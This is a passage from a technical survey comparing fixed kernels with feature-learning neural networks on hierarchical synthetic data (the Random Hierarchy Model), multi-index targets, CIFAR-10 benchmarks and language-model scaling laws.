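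Two comparisons are easy to merge. One is between fixed and learned features, and the other is between shallow and deep networks. The lazy convolutional network has depth but fixed features. The fully connected networks with one hidden layer that Cagnetta and colleagues trained under the maximal update parametrisation have learned features but no depth. Both fail on the RHM. For two levels, s = 2 and v = m = n_c = 8, there are 4,096 possible inputs, and the measured laws give:

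| Method | Features | Training examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional NTK, two hidden layers | fixed | error stays well above zero even with nearly all 4,096 |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | learned | a constant fraction of the 4,096 to reach 61% error |
| Fully connected, several hidden layers | learned | about 2,048 to reach 8.75% error |
| Convolutional, matched to the hierarchy | learned | about 512 to reach 8.75% error |

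The second and third rows isolate the effect of depth, since both networks are fully connected and learn features. At v = 8 the gap looks small, because the deep network already needs 2,048 examples, half of all inputs. The gap widens with the vocabulary, because the number of examples needed grows as v³ for the deep network and v⁴ for the shallow one. At v = 32, the deep network needs about 131,000 of the million possible inputs.

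Like the lazy experiment, this one covers only inputs of four symbols, so it cannot show directly how the number grows with input length.

### Targets that one hidden layer can learn

Depth is unnecessary if the target is a multi-index model, meaning a function of only a few directions of the input, y = g(u₁ · x, …, u_r · x) with small r. The difficult step is finding these directions. A network with one hidden layer can do this by aligning its neurons with them, and the readout then fits a function of r variables instead of d.

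*The merged-staircase property* considers inputs made of random bits and targets that are sums of products of a few of those bits. It shows that stochastic gradient descent on a network with one hidden layer can learn such a target from a number of examples proportional to d, the number of input bits, only if the products can be ordered so that each adds at most one new bit. Apart from exceptional cases, this condition is also sufficient. Earlier work on staircase functions needed specially sparse layers and a modified form of gradient descent.

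Take 100 bits, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the target

f = x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃.

The network can find the three relevant bits one by one:

1. At the start, x₁ is the only bit correlated with the target. The average of f · x₁ is 1, and for every other bit it is 0. Gradient descent therefore increases the weights on x₁.
2. The neurons now respond differently to x₁ = +1 and x₁ = −1. Among inputs with x₁ = +1, the target equals 1 + x₂ + x₂x₃, which is correlated with x₂.
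3. Among inputs with x₁ = x₂ = +1, the target equals 2 + x₃, which reveals x₃.

A fully connected kernel cannot use the first two terms to find the third. It treats all 161,700 products of three bits alike, so it needs on the order of 161,700 examples. The network needs on the order of 100, times a constant that does not depend on the number of bits. With 1,000 bits, the kernel needs on the order of 166 million examples, while the number the network needs grows tenfold.

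If the target is x₁x₂x₃ alone, there is no first step, as with any balanced parity. The theorem covers only targets with a fixed number of relevant variables, so it does not apply to the RHM, where that number grows with the input length.

### Targets that need another layer

Between these cases are targets in which many directions matter but combine into a few numbers. Dandi, Pesce and colleagues (2025), in *The Computational Advantage of Depth*, worked out how many examples such targets need. Their main example has Gaussian inputs with d variables. For d = 100, the label is computed as follows:

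1. Ten weighted sums of the input, z₁ to z₁₀, are formed. In general there are √d of them.
2. The polynomial (z² − 1) + (z³ − 3z) is applied to each sum, and the results are added with random weights to give a single number h.
3. The label is tanh(h), up to a scale factor.

The lowest-degree part of the target is quadratic, so a fixed kernel needs about d² examples to do better than predicting the average, and about d³ to learn the cubic part.

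A network with one hidden layer can learn the ten sums from about d × √d = d^1.5 examples, which is the number of unknown weights. Its readout then works with ten variables instead of 100 and can fit a cubic polynomial in them with (√d)³ = d^1.5 examples. But tanh also produces higher-degree terms. The next one has degree 6 in the ten sums, and fitting it takes (√d)⁶ = d³ examples.

A second hidden layer can learn h itself. Once it has done so, the readout only has to fit a function of one number.

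| Method | Start of learning, d = 100 | Next improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed kernel | d² = 10,000 | d³ = 1 million |
| One hidden layer | d^1.5 = 1,000 | d³ = 1 million |
| Two hidden layers | d^1.5 = 1,000 | none needed: the whole target is learned |

These figures leave out constants. In simulations, the kernel began to beat a constant prediction at d(d + 1)/2 examples (5,050 for d = 100) and never learned more than the quadratic part. The networks began to learn near d^1.5 examples, and those with two hidden layers reached a lower error than the best possible with one.

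Dandi and colleagues proved the result for two hidden layers only under a special procedure, which trains one layer at a time on fresh data, rescales the first layer's neurons after every step and takes a single corrected gradient step on the second layer. The proof also requires the number h to be correlated with the label. A label such as the sign of h₁h₂h₃, for three such numbers, violates this condition, as does a balanced parity. In the simulations, training all layers together in the ordinary way worked about as well as training them one at a time.

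The same reasoning extends to deeper targets. Suppose 10,000 variables are reduced to 100 numbers, then to 10, then to 1, with quadratic steps in between. Counting parameters suggests about a million examples for the first reduction, 100,000 for the second and 100 for the last, so the first reduction largely determines how many examples are needed. For these deeper targets, the proof shows only that one level can be learned when the level below is already perfectly known.

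### Kernels that learn their own metric

The dimension-counting bound does not cover a kernel that uses the labels to choose its similarity measure.

The best-known method of this type is the Recursive Feature Machine, which Radhakrishnan and colleagues proposed in 2024. They had observed that the directions along which a trained network's output changes most are closely related to the weights it has learned. As *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels* (2026) describes it, the method repeats these steps:

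1. Fit kernel regression with a similarity such as K(x, x') = exp(−(x − x')ᵀM(x − x')/c), where c is a constant. The matrix M is the metric, which at the start treats all directions equally.
2. Compute the gradient of the fitted function at each training input, multiply it by its own transpose and average over the inputs. The resulting matrix is large along directions in which the function varies.
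3. Take a power of this matrix, usually the square root, as the new M.

Suppose the input x has 100 Gaussian coordinates and the target is t³ − 2t, where t = u · x for an unknown unit vector u. The target is the sum of a linear part, t, and a purely cubic part, t³ − 3t. A fixed kernel needs on the order of a million examples to learn the cubic part. With somewhat more than 100 examples, it approximately learns the linear part, whose gradient is u everywhere. The new metric is then close to uuᵀ, so the next kernel depends on little besides t, and learning the cubic part becomes a one-variable problem.

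*Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace* (2026) proves a general result about the first round. The initial fit captures mainly the low-degree part of a multi-index target, but its gradients identify all the relevant directions. The number of examples the second fit needs is still only conjectured.

A related method learns one weight per input variable. *Iteratively reweighted kernel machines efficiently learn sparse functions* (2025) shows that it can learn staircase functions. If some term has to introduce p new variables at once, the method needs roughly d^(p−1/2) examples. For x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃x₄, p is 2, so with d = 100 the method needs roughly 1,000 examples, while a fixed kernel would need on the order of d⁴, or 100 million. The paper concludes that learning this kind of hierarchical structure is not unique to neural networks.

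The metric can also be trained directly. *Learning Multi-Index Models with Hyper-Kernel Ridge Regression* (Huang, Labarrière and colleagues, 2025) uses the kernel k(Bx, Bx') and minimises the penalised training error over both the predictor and the matrix B. The number of examples needed grows exponentially only with the number of relevant directions divided by the smoothness of the target, and polynomially with the input dimension. This guarantee holds for the exact minimiser, but the problem is not convex, and the paper's two algorithms are only guaranteed to reach a point where the gradient vanishes.

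Such points can be poor solutions, depending on the kernel. *A Compositional Kernel Model for Feature Learning* (Ruan, Liu and Jordan, 2025) analyses kernels with a learned weight on each input variable, assuming unlimited data. If y = x₁² and x₁ is symmetric around zero, the label depends on x₁ but has no linear correlation with it. When the weights start at zero, there is no training signal with a Gaussian kernel, but there is with a Laplace kernel, which responds to dependence of any shape. If y = x₁x₂ with independent symmetric variables, there is no signal at zero with either kernel, since neither variable is informative alone. Once x₂ has a nonzero weight, x₁ becomes detectable. The paper gives no sample counts, but the same obstacle stops deep networks on versions of the RHM without local correlations.

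All these kernels apply one linear map to the input. A learned metric can therefore emphasise some letters or positions of an RHM input, but it generally cannot give synonyms the same code. Doing so requires a nonlinear step at each level of the hierarchy.

### Spectral methods, one level at a time

Spectral methods can provide these steps without gradient descent. Tabanelli and colleagues considered targets built from two quadratic steps. With d = 100 Gaussian variables, ten random quadratic functions of the input give ten features, a quadratic function of these gives one number, and the label is a function of that number. Tabanelli and colleagues recover the steps in order:

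1. List the 5,050 quadratic terms (squares and products of two variables) for every example, centred and normalised.
2. Build a 5,050 × 5,050 matrix by averaging, over the examples, the label times the product of each two terms in the list. The average for unrelated terms is only noise.
3. Keep the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues stand out from the noise. They give the ten features.
4. Repeat the calculation with the ten features, which now takes only a 10 × 10 matrix.
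5. Fit a kernel regression to the single number that results.

The algorithm also finds the degree and number of the features by looking for the lowest degree at which a few eigenvalues stand out. The ten features have about 50,000 unknown coefficients. The algorithm is predicted to need d^2.5, or 100,000, examples, compared with 100 million for a fixed kernel.

In experiments with d between 80 and 140, the error and the match with the true features both changed near d^2.5. The proofs apply only when the number of features grows more slowly than d^(1/3), and they control the matrix only along the true features. The claim that the leading eigenvectors recover these features is a conjecture, though the experiments support it.

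Wortsman Zurich, Tabanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws from Sequential Feature Recovery*, gave the features unequal importance. The i-th feature has a weight proportional to i^(−γ). A feature can be recovered once the number of examples exceeds about d² divided by its squared weight, and they proved that this algorithm cannot recover it with substantially fewer. For d = 100, ten features and γ = 1, ignoring constants, the thresholds are:

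| Features recovered | Examples | Share of the label's variance still missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15,500 | 35% |
| 2 | 62,000 | 19% |
| 5 | 390,000 | 6% |
| 10 | 1.5 million | close to 0 |

A fixed kernel again needs about 100 million. With many features, the separate steps blend into a smooth learning curve with exponent β = 1 − 1/(2γ), which is 1/2 here. This exponent comes from the order in which features are learned, whereas in a fixed kernel it comes from eigenvalues fixed before training. For γ above 1/2, Wortsman Zurich and colleagues proved the exponent only when the final function is linear. The method is also given the form of the hierarchy in advance.

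*Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (2026) replaces the hand-picked quadratic terms with random nonlinear features. Each layer selects the directions most strongly related to the label, passes them through random neurons and sends the result to the next layer. The paper derives this filter as an approximation to training from small initial weights and hypothesizes that it describes how deep networks learn hierarchies. On a classification task, the filter outperformed networks trained by gradient descent with little data and few training steps.

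### Clustering on the Random Hierarchy Model

On the RHM itself, an explicit grouping step can need fewer examples than ordinary training. Cagnetta and colleagues tested a procedure that alternates gradient descent with clustering:

1. Take one gradient step on the first layer, which moves synonymous patches towards the same representation.
2. Sort the representations of all the patches into groups with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm.
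3. Replace each group with a new symbol, whose code is perpendicular to those of the other symbols.
4. Repeat on the shorter input, once per level.

The procedure should need only about √n_c · m^L examples instead of n_c · m^L, because it compares patches across all the classes at once. The squared distance between the representations of two patches is a sum over the n_c classes. Sampling noise raises this distance by about the same amount for every pair of patches, synonyms or not, so only the fluctuations in the noise make synonyms harder to identify, and these are smaller by a factor of √n_c. For v = m = n_c = 8 and three levels, the number of examples falls from 4,096 to about 1,450.

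They derived this for the case where every string is a valid input and tested it with three levels and s = 2. Learning curves for different v lined up better when the number of examples was divided by √n_c · m^L than when it was divided by n_c · m^L. It is not known whether ordinary training of a deep network can achieve the same saving.

### Beyond two levels

Every successful method here uses the labels to determine the representation, whether through gradients, a metric, eigenvectors or clusters. The methods differ in how many successive stages they learn this way. Kernels with a learned metric have a single linear stage, even if they re-estimate it many times. The spectral methods of Tabanelli, Wortsman Zurich and their colleagues have two quadratic stages followed by a readout, and whether they extend to deeper hierarchies is an open question. Low-degree filtering allows any number of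 layers, but it was compared with trained networks on a classification task whose hierarchy, if any, is unknown.

The clustering procedure has been run on three known levels. Korchinski and colleagues' stack of self-predicting modules covered three to seven levels, but it learned its hidden symbols from neighbouring parts of the input instead of from class labels. Ren and colleagues' layerwise ridge regression, in which each layer is close to a kernel method, has a proof for deep hierarchies.

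## Do kernels also fall behind on real images and text?

Infinite-width kernels fall behind trained convolutional networks on images, but by much less than on the Random Hierarchy Model. The best such kernel reported by 2023 classified 91% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 96% for a trained network of the same design. The evidence that hierarchy causes this gap is weaker than the evidence that the gap exists. For fully connected networks, the kernels often do better than the networks themselves. The main benchmark studies did not train a kernel on a language task, so there are no comparable results for text.

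### Benchmark accuracy from 2019 to 2023

Arora and colleagues made the first exact comparison by computing convolutional NTKs for all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. Their best kernel, with 11 layers and global average pooling, reached 77.4% accuracy. A trained network with the same layers and 1,024 channels reached 82.9%. They trained the network without batch normalisation, weight decay or data augmentation, so that it differed from the kernel in little besides width.

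Li, Wang and colleagues (*Enhanced Convolutional Neural Tangent Kernels*, 2019) improved the kernels by building in more knowledge about images. They proved that global pooling has the same effect as adding every shifted copy of each training image, with pixels that leave one edge re-entering at the other. Large shifts produce unrealistic pictures, so they averaged only over shifts of a few pixels, which raised the accuracy to 81%. They then added mirror images and passed the images through a layer of filters cut at random from the training images. This version reached 89%, matching AlexNet, an early deep convolutional network. Because the filters depend on the training images, though not on their labels, the features no longer come from random weights alone.

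In *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020) tested many variants of kernels and networks on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images. With data augmentation (randomly shifted and mirrored copies of the images), their best kernel with global pooling reached 84.8% accuracy, and a trained network with the same loss function reached 86.7%. The kernel that corresponds to training only the readout usually did better than the NTK, so moving the hidden weights without changing the features usually brought no benefit.

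In *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples* (2023), Adlam, Lee and colleagues spread the computation over many machines and used augmentation to expand the CIFAR-10 training set twentyfold, to a million images. Their kernel came from the Myrtle network, a small convolutional architecture with average pooling.

| Kernel | Training images | Kernel accuracy | Trained network |
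|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and colleagues: 11-layer NTK, global pooling | 50,000 | 77.4% | 82.9% (same layers) |
| Li and colleagues: readout-only kernel, local pooling, image-patch filters | 50,000 plus mirror images | 89% | 89% (AlexNet) |
| Lee and colleagues: readout-only kernel, global pooling | 45,000 plus augmentation | 84.8% | 86.7% (same layers) |
| Adlam and colleagues: 10-layer Myrtle kernel | 50,000 expanded to 1 million | 91.2% | 96.0% (Myrtle network) |

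These figures are now out of date. By 2020, networks pretrained on larger image collections had passed 99% on CIFAR-10. Kernels have not kept up, partly because they require so much computation. For 50,000 images, an ordinary distance-based kernel takes less than a minute to compute on one graphics processor, while the Myrtle kernel takes around 300 hours. Adlam and colleagues needed about 100 terabytes to store the kernel for five million images. Going from 32 × 32 pixels to ImageNet's usual 224 × 224 would multiply the computation for each kernel entry by 2,401.

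Newer work has focused more on finding better kernels than on setting a new record against networks. *Depth-induced NTK* (2025), for example, derives a kernel by increasing a network's depth instead of its width. After the underlying networks were trained, this kernel matched the usual one on two simple image datasets and clearly beat it on CIFAR-10.

The accuracies are hard to compare across years. The gap between kernel and network narrowed from 5.5 percentage points in 2019 to 4.8 in 2023, but the kernel made 1.3 times as many errors as the network in 2019 and 2.2 times as many in 2023. On CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set of similar photographs, the 2023 kernel scored 79.4% and the trained Myrtle network 89.8%.

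How far kernels fall behind also depends on the network they are compared with. The Myrtle kernel was trained on 1.6 million images from CIFAR-5m, a set of synthetic images sampled from a generative model of CIFAR-10, and reached 89.5% accuracy on new images from the same set. Adlam and colleagues list 89.4% for ResNet18, a widely used deep network, but that figure comes from an earlier study with its own training set, so the two were not compared on equal data.

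### Comparing exponents

Learning curves avoid some of these problems. Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, trained a Myrtle network with 64 channels to distinguish dogs from horses in CIFAR-5m. They compared it with its infinite-width NTK and with its empirical NTK, the kernel of the finite network at its random start. All three used the same optimiser and the same NTK scaling, so they would coincide at infinite width. The exponents β of the test error were:

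| Method | β | Extra data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical NTK at the start | 0.185 | about 42 times |
| Infinite-width NTK | 0.213 | about 26 times |
| Trained network | 0.307 | about 10 times |

A difference in accuracy at one training set size could mean only that one method needs, say, three times as much data as the other at every size. Their error curves would then be parallel on logarithmic axes. If the exponents differ, this factor grows with the size of the training set. If the kernel and the network had the same error at 1,000 examples, the kernel would need about 21 million examples to match the network's error at a million.

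Exponents also depend less on tuning than single scores do, which is why Vyas and colleagues chose them. Tripling the learning rate gave the network an exponent of 0.333, and dividing it by ten gave 0.262. Training without momentum, training on the full dataset at each step and training to convergence each gave an exponent of 0.29 or higher, well above that of the infinite-width NTK.

Width barely changed the exponent, which was 0.276 for networks with 16 channels and 0.279 for those with 1,024. But when Vyas and colleagues fixed the training set at 4,000 images and widened the network, its error first fell and then rose towards that of the infinite-width kernel. The rise was stronger on photographs of house numbers, where a smaller training set let them go up to 4,096 channels. Under the NTK scaling, a network learns features only because its width is finite, so extra width eventually increases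 its error.

Researchers also took the empirical NTK of a network after training. Refitting this kernel to the same examples gave almost exactly the network's own accuracy, so the change in the kernel accounts for the network's advantage. But freezing the kernel after training on 16,000 or 64,000 examples and fitting it to different amounts of data gave learning-curve exponents of only about 0.10. The network keeps improving its kernel as the dataset grows, so no single frozen kernel reproduces its learning curve.

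The measurements cover two classes at a time and a limited range of dataset sizes. The network's error falls as a faster power law than the kernel's, without the sudden drop from chance level to near zero that deep networks show on the Random Hierarchy Model. One possible reason is that some visual patterns are far more frequent than others. In versions of the model where pattern frequencies follow a power law, the error declines gradually instead.

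### A larger exponent without a hierarchy

Learning features can improve a power-law exponent even when the data are not hierarchical. In *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024) analysed lazy networks and noted that networks with changing features followed better power laws in experiments. Later that year, in *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*, they explained how this can happen.

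Their model takes the eigenfunctions of a network's initial kernel as its inputs and adds two layers of trainable weights. The first layer mixes the eigenfunctions into features and the second is the readout. A constant γ sets how fast the first layer learns, and γ = 0 gives lazy training. Each training step uses fresh examples, so the number of steps t also measures the amount of data. Suppose the lazy error falls as t^(−c). The exponent χ with feature learning then follows from a short argument:

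1. In lazy training, a component with eigenvalue λ takes a time of about 1/λ to learn. After time t, the components with λ below 1/t remain, and together they contribute an error of about (1/t)^c.
2. If c is below 1, no finite set of readout weights can fit the target exactly, so the weights keep growing. With feature learning, the kernel grows along with them, in proportion to t^(1−χ).
3. The larger kernel speeds up learning, so by time t only components with λ below about t^(−(2−χ)) remain. Their error is about t^(−c(2−χ)).
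4. This error must equal t^(−χ), which gives χ = 2c/(1+c).

For c = 0.25, feature learning raises the exponent to 0.4, so halving the error takes about 6 times as many steps instead of 16 times as many. For c above 1, the kernel stops growing and feature learning lowers the error only by a constant factor. Bordelon and colleagues note that real datasets typically have c below 1, where feature learning raises the exponent.

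The formula accurately predicted the exponents for four-layer ReLU networks that learned functions on a circle. It also fitted convolutional networks trained on a million synthetic handwritten digits. On CIFAR-5m, the error at first followed the formula and then fell faster than predicted. In the model behind the formula, features are always combinations of the initial ones, so the faster decline may come from new kinds of features. The experiment does not show whether these features were hierarchical.

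For dogs and horses, the formula converts the kernel exponent of 0.213 to 0.35, slightly more than the 0.307 that Vyas and colleagues measured. The comparison is loose, because they measured classification error and reused their training images, while the formula concerns squared error on fresh ones. Even so, a gap of this size can arise without hierarchical data.

### Where lazy training does as well or better

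The clearest cases of kernels doing better than networks involve fully connected networks. Lee and colleagues trained fully connected networks with layers of 2,048 neurons on CIFAR-10 and got 46% to 48% accuracy with basic training, or up to 56% after tuning the learning rate and weight decay. The corresponding kernels reached about 60%. Geiger and coworkers had already found the same pattern by changing only the output scale of each network, but they found the opposite with convolutional networks.

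Lee and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to finite networks' random starting weights, which affect their predictions and add to their test error. Averaging the predictions of 64 networks brought fully connected networks up to the level of the kernel. The same averaging lifted convolutional networks with pooling well above the best kernels, so randomness had been reducing their advantage.

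Petrini and coworkers proposed a different explanation in 2022. Feature learning concentrates the neurons on a few input directions, which helps if the label depends only on those directions. But the label of an image barely changes when the picture is slightly shifted or stretched, so a good predictor should vary smoothly under such changes. A sum over a few neurons is rougher than the lazy network's average over many directions. For random smooth functions on a sphere, they calculated that methods with fixed features have better learning curves. On images, they found that feature learning made the predictors sparser and less smooth, which they regard as a plausible cause of its lower accuracy.

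The kernels' lead over fully connected networks depends on the amount of data. With augmented images, the best fully connected networks of Lee and colleagues reached 69.4%, while the kernel of Adlam and colleagues reached 64.1% even with the dataset expanded twentyfold.

The Random Hierarchy Model may explain why feature learning does not help these fully connected networks on smaller datasets. On this synthetic task, a fully connected network needed more examples than a matched convolutional network by a factor equal to the input length. If a similar factor applied to the 1,024 pixel positions of a CIFAR-10 image, a task that a convolutional network learns from 10,000 examples would take a fully connected one about 10 million. The fully connected network would then have too little data to learn the hierarchy. No one has tested this extrapolation on images.

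Convolutional networks without pooling are an intermediate case. With three to six layers, Arora and colleagues found that the kernels beat the trained networks, reaching 64.5% accuracy against 60.0% at three layers. Lee and colleagues also found that these kernels beat networks with basic training, but combining weight decay with early stopping raised the networks' accuracy by 10 to 15 percentage points and put them ahead.

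Part of that gain may come from weight sharing, which has no effect on the kernel without pooling. Lee and colleagues tested this by shifting and cropping the test images. A wide network without pooling lost accuracy as quickly as a fully connected one, but a narrower network trained with weight decay lost it much more slowly. They conjecture that networks can exploit weight sharing only far from the kernel regime.

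Kernels are also competitive when data are scarce. In later experiments with 10 to 640 CIFAR-10 images, Arora and coworkers found that a convolutional NTK beat the much deeper ResNet-34 by 1 to 3 percentage points. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 images in 200 classes, Adlam and colleagues' kernel reached 44.7% accuracy. Two networks trained without augmentation had scored 43.1% and 45.4%.

Adlam and colleagues also tried data other than images:

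- **Proteins.** They predicted how mutations in a stretch of 28 amino acids affect the shell protein of a virus used in gene therapy. The kernel ranked the variants better than any previous method in three of the six tests, with a rank correlation of 0.64 instead of 0.48 in the clearest case. It did slightly worse in the other three.
- **Molecules.** On about 350,000 small molecules, the kernel reached an average precision of 0.265 in predicting biological activity. Comparable finite networks reached 0.202 and 0.227, and the best method 0.301.

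These datasets are not small, so a lack of data cannot be the whole explanation. The properties of a short stretch of protein may depend mostly on interactions between a few positions, which a convolutional kernel learns well, although Adlam and colleagues did not test this.

### Signs of hierarchy in natural data

One clue comes from how depth affects accuracy. Without pooling, the trained networks of Arora and colleagues improved steadily with depth, while their kernels peaked early:

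| Layers | Trained network | Kernel |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60.0% | 64.5% |
| 6 | 64.1% | 66.0% |
| 11 | 69.5% | 65.9% |
| 21 | 75.6% | 64.1% |

We would expect this if depth helped only when each layer could build on features learned by the previous layer. But deeper networks also combine information from larger parts of the image, which might help even without a hierarchy of parts. With pooling, both columns change little beyond six layers.

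Wyart's group roughly estimated how many training examples CIFAR-10 would require if it resembled the Random Hierarchy Model. With ten classes (n_c), 5 to 15 synonyms per part (m) and three levels (L), the law n_c·m^L gives about 1,000 to 30,000 examples. ResNet18 classifies the images well after training on roughly this many. This is weak evidence that CIFAR-10 resembles the model, since nobody has counted the levels or synonyms in photographs and the estimate spans a factor of about 27.

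In a more specific test, Petrini and coworkers measured how much a network's output changes under a small, smooth deformation of an image, divided by how much it changes under random noise of the same size. They found that the test error of 15 architectures on CIFAR-10 was close to 0.2√R, where R is this ratio. An R of 0.1 corresponds to an error of about 6%, and an R of 0.01 to about 2%. R is about 1 in networks with random weights, so networks acquire their stability to deformations through training.

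The sparse version of the Random Hierarchy Model, in which blanks surround the informative symbols, may explain why stability correlates with accuracy. Tomasini and Wyart found that networks became insensitive to small shifts of the parts and to synonyms at the same training set size. A network that has learned the hierarchy is therefore both stable and accurate, even if stability does not cause the accuracy. The correlation found on real images is compatible with this explanation, but a task with smooth labels and no hierarchy might produce it too.

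Diffusion models, which generate images by learning to remove noise, allow a test for hierarchical structure in images that does not depend on a classifier's accuracy. One can add noise to an existing image, let the model remove it and see what has changed. In a hierarchical model of data, a little noise alters only low-level details, but beyond a critical amount the class suddenly changes. In 2024, Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart found that a diffusion model trained on ImageNet also changed the class abruptly at a certain noise level, while low-level features changed gradually. Some of the original image's details survived in a picture of a different class.

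In a follow-up with Levi, they examined which parts of an image or text change together. Replacing a high-level symbol alters everything below it on the tree, so near the critical noise level the changes should come in large blocks. They found such blocks in both images and text, and the blocks were largest near that level. This is some of the most direct evidence that natural data have hidden levels, but it is not conclusive, because long-range correlations are also common near abrupt transitions in systems without a tree. It also does not show that a classifier needs the upper levels, since local textures may be enough to identify the class.

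### Correlations in text

Storage is a serious obstacle to using kernels on language. Bordelon and colleagues trained transformers on 100 million tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process. A kernel with one example per token would need about 40,000 terabytes, roughly 400 times as much as the kernel for five million images. The evidence on text therefore concerns whether hierarchical correlations can explain how trained models improve.

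In the Random Hierarchy Model with s = 2 and m = 8, each additional level of the tree doubles the distance between two symbols and divides their typical correlation by about 8, so the correlation falls roughly as the inverse cube of the distance. If each word depended only on the few words before it, correlations would instead fall exponentially. The slower, power-law decay in real text is therefore consistent with a hierarchy.

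Cagnetta, Raventós, Ganguli and Wyart (2026) used such statistics to predict the learning curves of language models without assuming a particular tree. Suppose the correlation between two tokens falls as n^(−u) with their distance n, and the further reduction in loss possible from reading more than n tokens falls as n^(−w). With P training tokens, chance correlations are about 1/√P in size, so a model can detect real ones up to a distance of about P^(1/(2u)). Its excess loss, meaning the loss above its limit, then falls as P^(−w/(2u)). With u = 1 and w = 1/2, for example, a model trained on a million tokens can detect correlations up to a distance of about 1,000, and halving its excess loss takes 16 times as many tokens.

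They measured both exponents in real text and compared the predicted learning curves with those of small GPT-style models trained on simple children's stories and on Wikipedia articles. The curves matched closely. The formula needs only the two decay rates, so it would work equally well for data with the same rates and no tree structure. The result supports the hierarchical theory's claim that models learn correlations in order of strength, but it does not establish that models recover hidden symbols from text.

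### Other explanations for the gap

Smooth power-law curves are easy to produce, so their cause is hard to infer. *Scaling Laws are Redundancy Laws* (2025) derives them from the redundancy of the data representation in kernel regression, where features stay fixed during training. Less redundant data gives steeper curves. The paper's experiments on synthetic Gaussian data agree with the theory.

Feature learning can also produce smooth power-law curves. In *Neural Quadratic Forms* (2026), a network with small initial weights learns features one at a time, each in a sudden step. If the features' growth rates and importance both follow power laws, the many steps add up to such a curve, with a predictable exponent. The hierarchical theory with unequal rule frequencies explains smooth curves in much the same way, but the features in *Neural Quadratic Forms* need not build on one another.

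The data may also have a few dominant directions, as in the case Ghorbani and colleagues analysed. A network that finds the relevant directions would have an advantage over kernels even if it learned only one layer. The Myrtle comparisons cannot separate this advantage from a benefit of learning several levels, since the trained network could gain from both.

Ordinary training also differs from the kernel limit in ways that have little to do with the data. Lee and colleagues found that a large learning rate and weight decay each raised the accuracy of most networks by one or two percentage points, and by more when combined. Both techniques break the correspondence with the kernel. Weight decay pulls the weights towards zero, whereas the penalty in kernel ridge regression pulls them towards their random starting values. Penalising finite networks for moving away from their starting values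 did not improve their accuracy.
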